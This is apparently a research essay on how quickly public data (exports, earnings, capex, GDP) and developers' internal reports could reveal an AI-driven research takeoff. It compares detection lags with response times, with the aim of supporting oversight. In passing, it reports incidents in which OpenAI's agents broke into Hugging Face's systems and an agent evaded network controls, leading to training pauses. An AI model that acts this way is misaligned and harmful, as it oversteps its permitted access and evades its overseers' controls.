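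South Korea, home of the largest makers of high-bandwidth memory, publishes export figures even faster. Its customs service releases figures for the first 10 days of a month on about the 11th and for the first 20 days on about the 21st, and the trade ministry releases the full month's figures on the 1st of the next. The figures list semiconductors separately, so a chip shipment can appear in public data within a day and rarely takes more than eleven days. However, one holiday can distort a ten-day figure, and because exports are reported in dollars, a doubling of memory prices would double the reported value of memory exports even if volumes stayed flat.

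Taiwan's finance ministry publishes each month's exports by product group and destination about a week after the month ends, so analysts can track shipments of computer equipment to the United States. The figures exclude servers that Taiwanese companies assemble in Mexico or the United States. They can also jump when buyers rush to import goods before a tariff starts.

US government statistics come later but cover private companies as well as listed ones. The Census Bureau publishes monthly estimates of construction spending, with a separate line for data centers, about a month after each month ends. That line excludes servers, which make up about two thirds of the cost of an AI data center according to Epoch AI, and the bureau revises it repeatedly. The Bureau of Economic Analysis includes computers in its estimate of business investment, which it publishes with gross domestic product (GDP)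 about 30 days after each quarter. That is no faster than an earnings call, and the estimate doesn't separate an AI laboratory's purchases from a bank's.

These agencies can also stop publishing. The US government shutdown in autumn 2025 delayed the first estimate of third-quarter GDP from 30 October to 23 December, so it came 84 days after the quarter ended instead of 30. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta all reported on 29 October as planned.

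Several data companies publish daily indexes of the hourly price of renting graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. When the number of chips is fixed for months, extra demand raises the price, so rental prices could react to a takeoff well before anybody could build a data center in response. But most AI computing never reaches this market. The largest companies use their own chips or sign multi-year contracts, and a developer that moves its chips from customers to research does not rent anything. Prices also rise when a supplier has a bad quarter and fall when a newer chip comes out.

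Satellite images can show a new site within days of construction starting, a year or more before the company records most of the capex. The delay comes from analysts, who need a recent, cloud-free image and a reason to look at that site. Images are much less useful for tracking servers, as Epoch AI's overestimate at Abilene showed. If a company fills buildings it already owns, images might never show any change except some extra cooling equipment.

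The table gives each source's lag from the event it measures to publication, for an event on any day of the month or quarter.

| Source | Event | Days until publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPU rental indexes | A change in rental prices | About 1 |
| Korean exports | Memory chips leave the country | About 1 to 11 |
| Taiwanese exports | Servers leave the country | About 8 to 39 |
| TSMC's monthly revenue | TSMC delivers chips | 10 to 40 |
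| US construction spending | Builders do the work | About 30 to 62 |
| Earnings releases | Equipment arrives | About 23 to 127 |
| Form 10-Q, at the deadline | A company signs a contract | 40 to 131 |
| GDP, first estimate | A business buys equipment | About 30 to 121 |

The sources that publish quickly give less advance notice than the table suggests, because most of them measure something that happens long after the decision to spend. Suppose a company orders servers on 1 July 2030. It reports 30 days after the quarter ends, so the new commitment appears in its 10-Q on about 30 October. If TSMC could start on the chips at once and delivered them in October, it would publish its October revenue by 10 November, eleven days after the 10-Q. If the servers then left Taiwan in December, they would appear in the export figures in early January. They would reach the buyer in January and appear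 in the capex it reports at the end of April 2031.

The quarterly report reveals the order first here, despite its delay, because it records the commitment at signing. If the buyer reported half-yearly, the commitment would first appear in the 10-K, around 1 March 2031, almost four months after the order was included in TSMC's reported revenue. Outsiders could spot the order there only if it were enormous or several buyers ordered at the same time, because TSMC's total covers hundreds of customers. Shou-Min Tsao and colleagues, another team the SEC cites, found that Taiwanese companies that volunteer monthly earnings attract more analysts and more accurate forecasts. This is some evidence that people make good use of monthly figures, at least for forecasting a single company's profits.

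### Reports from inside the laboratories

All of these sources measure money, goods or buildings. In a software-driven takeoff, AI's share of the research and the pace of software improvement would change first, and only the developers can measure those directly. Chan and colleagues think governments should consider requiring developers to report both, in a standard form, to officials and independent auditors.

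They suggest three groups of information. The first would help to judge whether an explosion is likely, and it includes how a company divides its research spending between people, computing for experiments and computing for AI systems that do research. Published accounts leave out this division. If a laboratory moved half its chips from serving customers to running automated researchers, its capex figure would stay the same, but the reported division would change greatly. The second group would help to detect the start of an explosion, and includes the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of gains in algorithmic efficiency. The third concerns oversight, such as how a company decides to use its research systems more widely internally, and what incidents have occurred.

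SB 53, a Californian law of 2025, already requires the largest AI developers to send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months. Chan and colleagues judge that existing rules, including SB 53, either don't adequately cover the use of AI for research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. Companies also choose the wording of these summaries, which would make one quarter's hard to compare with the next.

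The lag would depend on how often governments asked developers to report. With quarterly reports due 30 days after the quarter, it would average 75 days, the same as for an earnings release. If developers reported monthly within ten days, as Taiwanese companies do with revenue, it would average 25 days. Either way, the lag would start when the research changed. Capital-spending data would add the time managers take to respond and possibly the time suppliers take to deliver.

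Besides written reports, Chan and colleagues propose that governments could require outside experts to evaluate AI systems before a company uses them internally, or could place auditors or supervisors inside the company. They compare this with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose inspectors work at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. An inspector on site might notice within days that the company had moved most of its chips to automated research.

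Such reports would have weaknesses too. Accountants took decades to agree on what counts as capex, and there is no agreed way to count "research contributions" by an AI, so a developer could choose definitions that made it look responsible or impressive. Chan and colleagues leave open how capable a company's AI should be before the stricter rules apply, and a threshold set too high would miss a laboratory that caught up quickly. They want the information to go to governments and auditors, so investors and the public might still have to rely on companies' accounts.

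## How quickly past surges in AI demand showed up in capital data

Few outsiders have seen how AI companies do their research, so most have had to rely on published spending and sales figures. Two surges in demand since 2022 and a rapid change in Anthropic's research give some idea of how long the evidence takes to appear, although none of the three was a takeoff.

### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people signed up within a week. The largest cloud companies took far longer to increase their spending. The table shows the combined amount that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta reported spending on property and equipment, including Meta's payments on finance leases, which work much like purchases on credit.

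| Quarter | Combined capex | Change on a year earlier | Last of the four reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2022 | $40 billion | +8% | 2 February 2023 |
| January to March 2023 | $34 billion | −4% | 27 April 2023 |
| April to June 2023 | $34 billion | −10% | 3 August 2023 |
| July to September 2023 | $37 billion | −6% | 26 October 2023 |
| October to December 2023 | $43 billion | +9% | 1 February 2024 |
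| January to March 2024 | $45 billion | +30% | 30 April 2024 |

In the three quarters after ChatGPT's launch quarter, the four companies' capital spending was lower than a year earlier. The first rise after that, of 9%, became public on 1 February 2024, 428 days after ChatGPT's release. It was unremarkable, because spending had also risen by 8% in the launch quarter. The 30% rise in early 2024 was much harder to dismiss, and it became public 17 months after the release.

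Amazon had built too many warehouses during the pandemic, and its capex fell from $16.6 billion in late 2022 to $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2023, which hid part of the change. Leaving Amazon out would not have given a clear signal either. The other three companies spent 24% more in the last quarter of 2023 than a year earlier, but their year-on-year growth in the last quarter of 2022 had been 30%, mostly because of Meta.

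Nvidia's sales forecast signaled the surge in AI demand 11 months before the cloud companies reported a clear rise in capex. On 24 May 2023, 175 days after ChatGPT's release, Nvidia reported quarterly sales of $7.19 billion and forecast $11.00 billion for the next quarter, plus or minus 2%. The forecast was a third higher than Nvidia's best quarter until then, and actual sales came to $13.5 billion.

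Nvidia could grow that fast while its largest customers' budgets did not because those customers changed what they bought. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said in May 2023 that a trillion dollars' worth of data center equipment would move from general-purpose chips to specialised ones. Nvidia's data center sales rose by $6 billion between the quarters that ended in April and July, while the four companies' total capex fell slightly. Some of the buyers were also start-ups and smaller cloud companies. A large shift towards AI may therefore not show up in total capex if companies cut other spending to pay for it.

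Capex guidance was mixed. On 25 April 2023, a month before Nvidia's forecast, Microsoft told investors to expect a material rise in the next quarter's capex because of AI. In July, Meta cut its forecast for the year from $30–33 billion to $27–30 billion, partly because of savings on non-AI servers and partly because of late deliveries. An outsider who saw only Meta's guidance would have concluded that the company was not part of the boom.

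Nvidia's forecast could also have been a false alarm. A slump in demand from gamers had left the company's sales 13% lower than a year before, so part of the forecast rise could have been a recovery. Customers who feared a shortage may have ordered more chips than they needed. Those explanations became unlikely only after another quarter or two of results.

The delays also depend on the starting date. OpenAI finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind the first ChatGPT, in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Nvidia's forecast came nine months after training ended, and the clear rise in capex came 20 months after. Outsiders could try ChatGPT for most of the time before the forecast, but they might have no new model to try during a takeoff that a company kept internal.

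### The rush for AI agents in 2026

Companies began to use AI agents much more in early 2026. These systems carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and testing software, with little supervision. Anthropic (2026) announced on 6 April that its run-rate revenue, which scales up recent sales to a full year, had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. More than 1,000 business customers were each spending over $1 million a year, twice as many as in February.

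At that pace, revenue would grow almost 100-fold in a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May that the company had planned capacity for tenfold growth a year, according to the French technology site Clubic. Coding was a large part of the boom. By June, Anthropic's coding agent was producing 2.6 million changes a week to public projects on GitHub, the main code-sharing website, or 4.5% of the total, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. GitHub was struggling to add capacity fast enough.

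Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Much of that acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. If one company earns $20 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns $9 billion and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 5.5-fold in the first year and 7.2-fold in the second, even though neither company's growth rate changes.

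The forecasts of 2026 capex from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft rose during the same months. The January, July and October totals come from Fitzgerald, and the count after first-quarter results comes from the Financial Times, as reported by Tom's Hardware.

| Published with | Forecast capex for 2026, four companies |
|---|---|
| Fourth-quarter results, from January | More than $640 billion |
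| First-quarter results, from late April | About $725 billion |
| Second-quarter results, from July | $720–745 billion |
| Third-quarter results, from October | $720–740 billion |

Companies therefore raised their guidance within about four months of the start of the surge, though the surge may not have been the reason. The same Financial Times count put 2025 capex at $410 billion, and the companies had already planned nearly three quarters of the rise to $725 billion by the time they reported in January and February. Customers' demand for agents could explain at most the remaining $85 billion or so.

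Even that figure is probably too high. Microsoft's forecast rose from $140 billion in January to $175 billion in July, but the January number was Fitzgerald's own estimate. The other three companies raised the midpoints of their forecasts by a total of $52.5 billion, or about 10%, although Anthropic's revenue had more than tripled.

The response was small partly because Anthropic was only one customer. In May 2026, Epoch AI summed up one finding as "Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)" in *Our latest work*, a list of its recent research. Another reason is that the chips Anthropic wanted would not exist for some time. Its April announcement included a deal with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for computing capacity that would start to come online in 2027.

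Broadcom disclosed in an SEC filing that Anthropic's share was about 3.5 gigawatts and that Anthropic's use of the capacity depended on its "continued commercial success", according to CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. At Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would cost about $154 billion. Alphabet's purchase commitments rose by nearly $500 billion in the same quarter, but outsiders could not tell how much of the rise, if any, came from this deal, because some of the chips might appear only in Broadcom's accounts.

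Capex also rose quickly, but it was a poor guide to the surge. Fitzgerald's growth rates imply that the four companies spent about $133 billion in the first quarter, $172 billion in the second and $210 billion in the third. Investors learned of the 29% increase in the second quarter at the end of July, almost seven months after the surge began. Many of the servers behind that increase must have been ordered before Anthropic's customers started spending so much.

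Careful counts of the same spending can also disagree. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish financial-news report, puts the four companies' capex for the first nine months of 2026 at $496.7 billion, up 93% from a year earlier. Fitzgerald's total is over $515 billion, probably because he includes finance leases. The gap of about $18 billion is about a third of the $52.5 billion by which three of the companies raised their forecasts. An analyst who switched from one count to the other halfway through the year could therefore mistake the difference for a change in spending.

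The combined forecast hardly moved between July and October. Meta raised the lower end of its range by $5 billion, and Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) reports the same October total as Fitzgerald. Extra servers ordered in autumn are unlikely to arrive before the end of the year, so new demand would mostly raise the following year's forecast. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 but gave no figure.

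Amazon's 2026 guidance was also hard to reconcile with its spending. By the end of September, the company had spent $175.7 billion of the $220 billion it forecast for the year. That left about $44 billion for the fourth quarter, little more than half of Fitzgerald's figure for the third. Either deliveries had been concentrated in the summer, or Amazon was on course to exceed its forecast.

A shortage of cash could also keep spending from rising as much as demand. The four companies' free cash flow, the money left after running the business and paying for capex, was $62 billion over the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. If demand jumped again, the companies might have to borrow much more to expand capex, and if a company couldn't borrow enough, its capex wouldn't jump.

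### How much of the rise was prices?

When chips are scarce, companies may pay more for the same number of them. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A shortage like this should push up GPU rental prices. But owners of scarce chips can also charge more when chips become more expensive to make, so a higher rental price would not show whether demand or manufacturing costs had risen.

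Memory prices had started rising before the surge in agents was visible. In early January 2026, the market-research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory chips would rise by 55–60% in the first quarter. Epoch AI found that by May, memory made up nearly two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components.

How much a rise in memory prices affects chip buyers depends on how sellers set their prices. Nvidia expected a gross margin of about 75% in the quarter to July 2026, or $25 of cost per $100 of sales. Suppose components account for all of that cost and memory for two thirds of it, or about $16.70. If memory prices had just doubled, the same chip would previously have cost about $8.30 less to make. A seller that passed on only the extra cost would have raised its price by 9%, from $91.70 to $100, while one that kept its margin at 75% would have raised it by 50%,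 from about $66.70.

Alphabet said that servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter. At that share, a 9% rise in server prices adds about 6% to the cost of the same infrastructure, and a 50% rise adds about a third. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta raised their combined forecasts by 10% in the first half of the year, so the smaller price rise alone could explain more than half of the revision, and the larger one more than all of it. The doubling is hypothetical, and long-term contracts would have protected some buyers, so the calculation gives only a sense of scale. But the possible effect is large enough that the revision can't be used to measure how many more chips the companies decided to buy.

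The shortage also weakened the signal that had worked best in 2023, Nvidia's sales forecast, because full factories have little room to turn a surge in orders into a surge in sales. In May 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly sales of $81.6 billion and forecast $91.0 billion for the next quarter, a rise of 12%, compared with 53% in the forecast of May 2023. Its data center sales had grown by 21% in a quarter, which was fast but not obviously out of line for a business that had nearly doubled in a year.

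Share prices can react faster than any of these figures. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025 as investors reacted to a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But DeepSeek had released the model a week earlier, and the share price recovered within months.

### Research led by AI at Anthropic

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published its first index of how much of its AI research and development was done by AI. Epoch AI's scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without humans. At AL4, where Anthropic says its model Claude "leads", the AI can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning that AI at least collaborated with people,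 and none was at AL5.

The index measures delegation, not the speed of research. The Next Web reported that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the bottleneck. Anthropic also used AI to rate AI's work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists this among the method's weaknesses, along with the lack of any standard way to measure such things. If the AI's ratings became more generous between February and August, that alone would have raised the index.

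METR, which tests AI systems independently, used Anthropic's internal data to investigate whether research there had sped up. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to a summary on the website Globaia, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, mostly by helping human researchers.

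METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, according to Globaia. If that is right, data on chips and buildings could not have revealed the speed-up, because something else caused it. The evidence is hard for anyone else to check because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

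In any case, the published capital data and the index moved at different times, and nobody could have matched them even with hindsight. Most of the upward revision for 2026 came in April, while the combined forecast fell slightly between July and October, just after the index had risen to 26%. An analyst who believed that every rise in capex meant more automated research would have been most worried in spring and less worried in autumn.

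Anthropic's agents also used too little of the world's computing to stand out. In August, about 30,000 of them were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Even if each had kept a whole processor busy, they would have needed only about a quarter as many processors as the 110,000 that xAI first switched on at Colossus 2. This estimate excludes the agents' experiments, which could have used far more, but Anthropic was already paying for research computing and could move it between projects.

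Capex reports don't show how companies divide their computing among different uses, but Anthropic has published a few figures. In one week in July, safety work used about 6% of its computing for AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing for the AI-driven part of that work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside companies can show how much AI speeds up its own development, so public benchmarks can't fill the gap.

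Inside information arrived faster than capital data would have, though by less than one might expect. Anthropic published its August figure 17 days after the month ended, but outsiders learned about the whole climb since February at once, almost seven months after it began. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by then. METR published the review 113 days after that date. If Amazon had signed a contract for servers on 15 July, it would have reported the contract at the end of October, about a week before METR's review.

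### Training pauses and spending plans

If capital spending followed AI companies' activity from month to month, the pauses of August and September 2026 should appear in the spending data. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The August pause lasted two weeks. Anthropic also suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In late September OpenAI stopped other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tool use, and leading executives called for a slower pace across the industry.

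The cloud companies reported a month later, with their spending plans almost unchanged. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) described strong growth in both companies' cloud businesses on 28 October. Only Microsoft lowered its forecast for the year, by $5 billion, and it blamed late deliveries. Nothing in the published figures suggests that a slower pace at OpenAI made those deliveries less urgent, though it may have. Alphabet and Amazon both planned to spend more in 2027.

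Investors may have noticed the pauses and still seen little reason to cut spending. If a two-week pause left a tenth of a company's chips idle, the company would lose about 0.4% of its computing for the year and still owe its cloud providers the rent. It could also give the idle chips to other researchers or to customers, many of whom were short of computing. A cloud company that expects to use its buildings for decades has little reason to cancel one over a pause of a few weeks. Only a long pause, or a rule that companies expected to last, would give it a reason to cut orders. Fitzgerald made that exception when he predicted about $1 trillion of capex in 2027, "Barring some serious “pacing” of the AI market."

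OpenAI and Anthropic make the training decisions, while the four companies that analysts follow most closely for capital spending mostly supply the computing. A supplier with a waiting list can keep to its construction schedule whether one customer slows down or speeds up.

### Rises with other causes

All three episodes were already known to be important before anyone looked for them in the spending data, which makes it easy to find a rise that fits. A fairer test would be to start with the spending data and count how often a sharp rise was related to AI.

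An analyst who looked only at the combined capex of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, and from 2020 treated any annual rise of 30% or more as a warning, would have had two false alarms before ChatGPT existed. The total rose from about $70 billion to $96 billion in 2020, then by about a third to $128 billion in 2021. Amazon was responsible for most of the first increase and about two thirds of the second, and much of its spending went into warehouses and delivery for people who had started shopping online in the pandemic.

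The alarm would not have gone off in 2022 or 2023, including the whole first year after ChatGPT's release. It would have gone off again for 2024, correctly but late, and then stayed on because the companies' spending grew even faster in 2025 and 2026. A rise of 30% no longer distinguished one year from the next. To notice the rush for agents, the analyst would have needed a new threshold, and could have chosen a sensible one only after seeing how fast spending was growing without that rush.

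## Which takeoff speeds the data could catch in time

To keep working during a boom, an alarm has to compare new spending with the recent trend. How soon it goes off depends on the size of the change and on how much spending normally varies.

### How many quarters a jump takes to show

By the Financial Times' count, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend 77% more on capex in 2026 than in 2025. Growth rates are easier to add up as logarithms. The natural logarithm of 1.77 is 0.571, so on this trend the logarithm of capex rises by 0.143 a quarter, which means capex grows about 15%. If a takeoff raised growth to 200% a year, capex would triple every year and its logarithm would rise by 0.275 a quarter, 0.132 more than on the current trend.

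Suppose also that growth in a typical quarter differs from the trend by 0.08, or about 8%, because of late deliveries or seasonal patterns. Averaging over *n* quarters shrinks this noise to 0.08 ÷ √*n*, the standard error. A common test raises the alarm when average growth is two standard errors above the old trend. The jump reaches that level after

(2 × 0.08 ÷ 0.132)² ≈ 1.5 quarters

which means two quarterly reports in practice. Bad luck could still hide the jump, and the chance of an alarm after two reports is only 63%. Replacing the 2 in the formula with 2.84 gives the wait for an 80% chance, which is three quarters.

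The figure of 0.08 is invented and may be too low. From the last quarter of 2022 to the first quarter of 2024, quarterly changes in the four companies' combined capex ranged from −15% to +16%, with a standard deviation of 0.12. That may be too high, since it comes from only five changes, which include Amazon's cuts to its warehouse spending. The table uses both values.

| New growth rate | Quarterly noise | Quarters to pass the test on average | Quarters for an 80% chance |
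|---|---|---|---|
| 200% a year | 0.08 | 2 | 3 |
| 200% a year | 0.12 | 4 | 7 |
| 120% a year | 0.08 | 9 | 18 |
| 120% a year | 0.12 | 20 | 40 |

A jump to 120% a year would enormously change the companies' finances, but an analyst might need two to ten years to be confident that it had happened.

These waits assume that the analyst knows the old trend exactly and which quarter to start averaging from, and that errors are unrelated from one quarter to the next. They also assume that growth changes all at once. If companies have to build data centers first, capex rises slowly for a year and the wait gets longer. The assumption of unrelated errors may make the waits look too long, because a late delivery lowers one quarter's figure and raises the next, so some errors cancel out.

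An analyst could loosen the test by raising the alarm after a single quarter that is one standard error above the trend. With noise of 0.08, this would catch the jump to 200% in its first quarter 74% of the time. It would also raise a false alarm in 16% of ordinary quarters, which means a 50% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A threshold of two standard errors would cut that yearly chance to 9%, but would catch the jump in its first quarter only 36% of the time.

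Fitzgerald's growth rates imply that the four companies' capex grew by 29% in the second quarter of 2026 and 22% in the third. With noise of 0.08, the second quarter alone was 1.4 standard errors above the trend, so the looser test would have raised an alarm at the end of July. The stricter test would not have, even with both quarters. The companies' full-year forecasts left about $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, roughly what they spent in the third. If those forecasts are right, growth will nearly stop for a quarter and the July alarm will look false.

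Publishing more often would shorten the wait only a little. If the errors in monthly growth are unrelated too, three monthly figures contain about as much information on the trend as one quarterly figure, so the large jump takes about 4.4 months of data to pass the test either way. That means waiting for five months of data with monthly figures and six with quarterly figures.

### How long people have taken to recognise a change

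People have often needed more than two or three quarters to agree that a trend has changed. The committee that dates US recessions for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American research organisation, announced the start of the last four between about four and twelve months after they began. In November 2001 it announced that a recession had started in March, and it later dated the end of that recession to the same November. In June 2020 it announced a recession that had already ended in April. The committee waits on purpose, to avoid revising its dates later.

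The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also designed its Takeoff Tracker, a set of 12 indicators of explosive growth, to be cautious. An indicator counts as mild evidence of takeoff if its one-year average is at or above the 80th percentile of its normal range, and as strong evidence if the average is at or above the 95th. An average at or below the 20th percentile counts as evidence against takeoff.

In June 2026 two indicators gave strong evidence, three gave mild evidence and seven were neutral. Both strong indicators, the share of income that goes to capital and the share of software and research in business assets, were continuing a rise that began long before modern AI. The Lab holds each indicator's trend flat at its 2010 level when calculating the normal range, so an indicator that keeps rising as it did before can count as evidence. The Lab chose this method because it treats a persistent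 trend as informative.

The one-year average also delays detection. If an indicator jumped overnight by twice the amount needed to cross a threshold, its average would cross after six months. If it jumped by just enough, the average would take a full year. The Lab also leaves out the ratio of capital to output, the measure closest to an investment boom. The ratio might rise at first, as companies accumulate some kinds of capital before output grows much, but in an explosion each unit of capital would eventually produce more, which would lower it.

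Measures of AI itself have similar problems. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many tests. Epoch AI used data up to December 2025 to look for a change in how fast the top score was rising. It compared a single straight line with two lines that meet at a break, trying 5,000 possible break dates. The best fit put the break on 8 April 2024, with the top score rising by about 8 points a year before and 15 points a year after.

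Epoch AI had 20 months of data after April 2024, its estimated date for the speed-up, but the date was still uncertain. Its 90% interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and its interval for the size of the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The analysis covered 149 models, but only the 17 that set a new record determined the trend. Epoch AI now describes a steady rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Analysts can therefore agree that AI progress sped up in 2024 but choose starting dates five months apart.

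Acceleration can also be hard to detect in a short data series. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed none, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could not tell whether progress on those tasks had stayed steady or the series was too short to show a change.

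Faster detection is possible, but it brings false alarms. In simulations, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method behind Epoch AI's index, detected a doubling in the pace of AI progress within two or three months when noise was moderate. Noise had the largest effect, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. When the simulated pace did not change, the method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. It also missed the one real case, a break it found in historical data in spring 2024, because it estimated a speed-up of 1.95 times, just under the twofold threshold for detection.

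Outsiders learn of faster progress later when the strongest models are not public. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, and published it a week later, about 13 months after the faster growth began. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had given 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models.

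The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could make a reasonable case that the pace had not changed, apart from a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos model. Allowing two quarters for detection is therefore optimistic.

### How long a response takes

Companies can stop work within days, while governments can take years to make a law. The table shows how long each response took, counted from the event that prompted it or, for the EU, from the proposal.

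| Response | Starting point | Response date | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops training and testing that uses tools | An agent evades network controls, 20 September 2026 | By 25 September 2026 | 5 days |
| OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | It traces the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, 20 July 2026 | 18 August 2026 | 29 days |
| US government and six technology companies sign an accord | The same discovery | 29 September 2026 | 71 days |
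| EU AI Act enters into force | European Commission's proposal, 21 April 2021 | 1 August 2024 | 39 months |
| Commission can fine makers of general-purpose AI | The same proposal | 2 August 2026 | 63 months |

The dates for OpenAI come from reports by Axios and the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked the September pause to incidents from the summer instead, in which case OpenAI took much longer than five days.

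President Trump and the six companies signed the accord quickly, partly because it requires little. It is voluntary, and it leaves the companies to set up the internal controls and outside audits it describes. After signing, a company could take months to hire an auditor.

Every fast response in the table followed an incident that the people responsible could not easily deny, but a rise in capex is much easier to explain away. A government would first have to persuade companies, and perhaps courts, that higher spending meant a takeoff rather than a boom or higher memory prices. A government that had written emergency plans and run war games, as Chan and colleagues suggest, might match OpenAI's 29 days, but without that preparation even the accord's 71 days looks optimistic.

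### Adding up the delays

Suppose companies need two months from the start of a takeoff to notice what their AI can do, find the money and place more orders. A report published 30 days after each quarter includes new purchase commitments. On average the extra orders start halfway through a quarter, so an analyst who wants two full quarters of data waits a month and a half for the next quarter to begin, six months for the data and one month for publication. For half-yearly reports, the wait for the next period to begin averages three months.

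Monthly figures from chip manufacturers come out about ten days after the month ends, but they record deliveries rather than orders. If chips take three months to make, an order placed in July affects October's figure. The table below assumes that factories have spare capacity and that the order is large enough to stand out among other customers' orders. Both assumptions make the monthly data look more useful as a warning.

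| Delay in months | Quarterly reports | Half-yearly reports | Monthly data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies notice and order | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Orders become deliveries | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Enough data accumulates | 7.5 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Publication | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Prepared response | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11.5 | 13 | About 12 |

The three totals are close. Half-yearly reporting adds only six weeks to the quarterly total, because an analyst with quarterly reports has to wait for a second one anyway. This holds only for a change that takes six months of data to confirm. If one quarter's figures were enough, half-yearly reports would be much slower. The time suppliers take to make the chips offsets most of the advantage of monthly data.

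Comparing these totals with the five takeoff lengths shows which takeoffs the data could catch in time. The comparison is generous because it assumes that people can still change the outcome until the last day of the takeoff.

| Length of takeoff | Quarterly reports | Half-yearly reports | Monthly data | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks | 10 months late | 11 months late | 10 months late | Visible only in hindsight |
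| 4 to 6 months | 5.5 to 7.5 months late | 7 to 9 months late | 6 to 8 months late | Visible only in hindsight |
| 12 to 18 months | 0.5 to 6.5 months early | Between 1 month late and 5 months early | Up to 6 months early | In time only with a prepared response |
| 3 years | 24 months early | 23 months early | 24 months early | In time for a pause or an accord, but not for a new law |
| A decade | 9 years early | 9 years early | 9 years early | In time for a new law |

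The conclusion about takeoffs of 12 to 18 months is the least certain. If people lost their chance to act two thirds of the way through an 18-month takeoff, the response based on quarterly reports would be ready only two weeks before then. With noise of 0.12, an analyst would need four quarters of data instead of two, and the response would not be ready until month 17.5. A response as slow as the accord would take more than a month longer in each case.

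A three-year takeoff leaves plenty of time for a pause, but not for legislation that takes as long as the EU AI Act did. The warning would arrive after ten and a half months, and the law would enter into force 39 months later, more than a year after the takeoff had ended.

Slower takeoffs may also cause smaller changes in spending. If a three-year takeoff raised capex growth from 77% to 120% a year instead of 200%, the analyst would need nine quarters of data, and the response would be ready after about 32 months. A takeoff long enough to give two years' warning might then give only four months.

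### Counting from the first automation

These conclusions all depend on when the takeoff starts. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of AI research speeding up substantially before full automation. If the takeoff starts with that earlier acceleration, it lasts longer and people have more time to respond.

If Forethought's five-year gradual boost grows in a straight line to its median level, software progress reaches three times its earlier pace in about 14 months, almost four years before the boost peaks. That would double the overall pace of AI progress if software accounted for half of it before the boost and computing power kept growing at the old rate.

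METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to that doubling, but the company may not be on Forethought's schedule. thezvi argues that a simple extrapolation of METR's results puts AI that can improve itself less than a year away. A response based on quarterly reports takes 11.5 months, which would easily be fast enough with four years to go but probably too slow with less than one.

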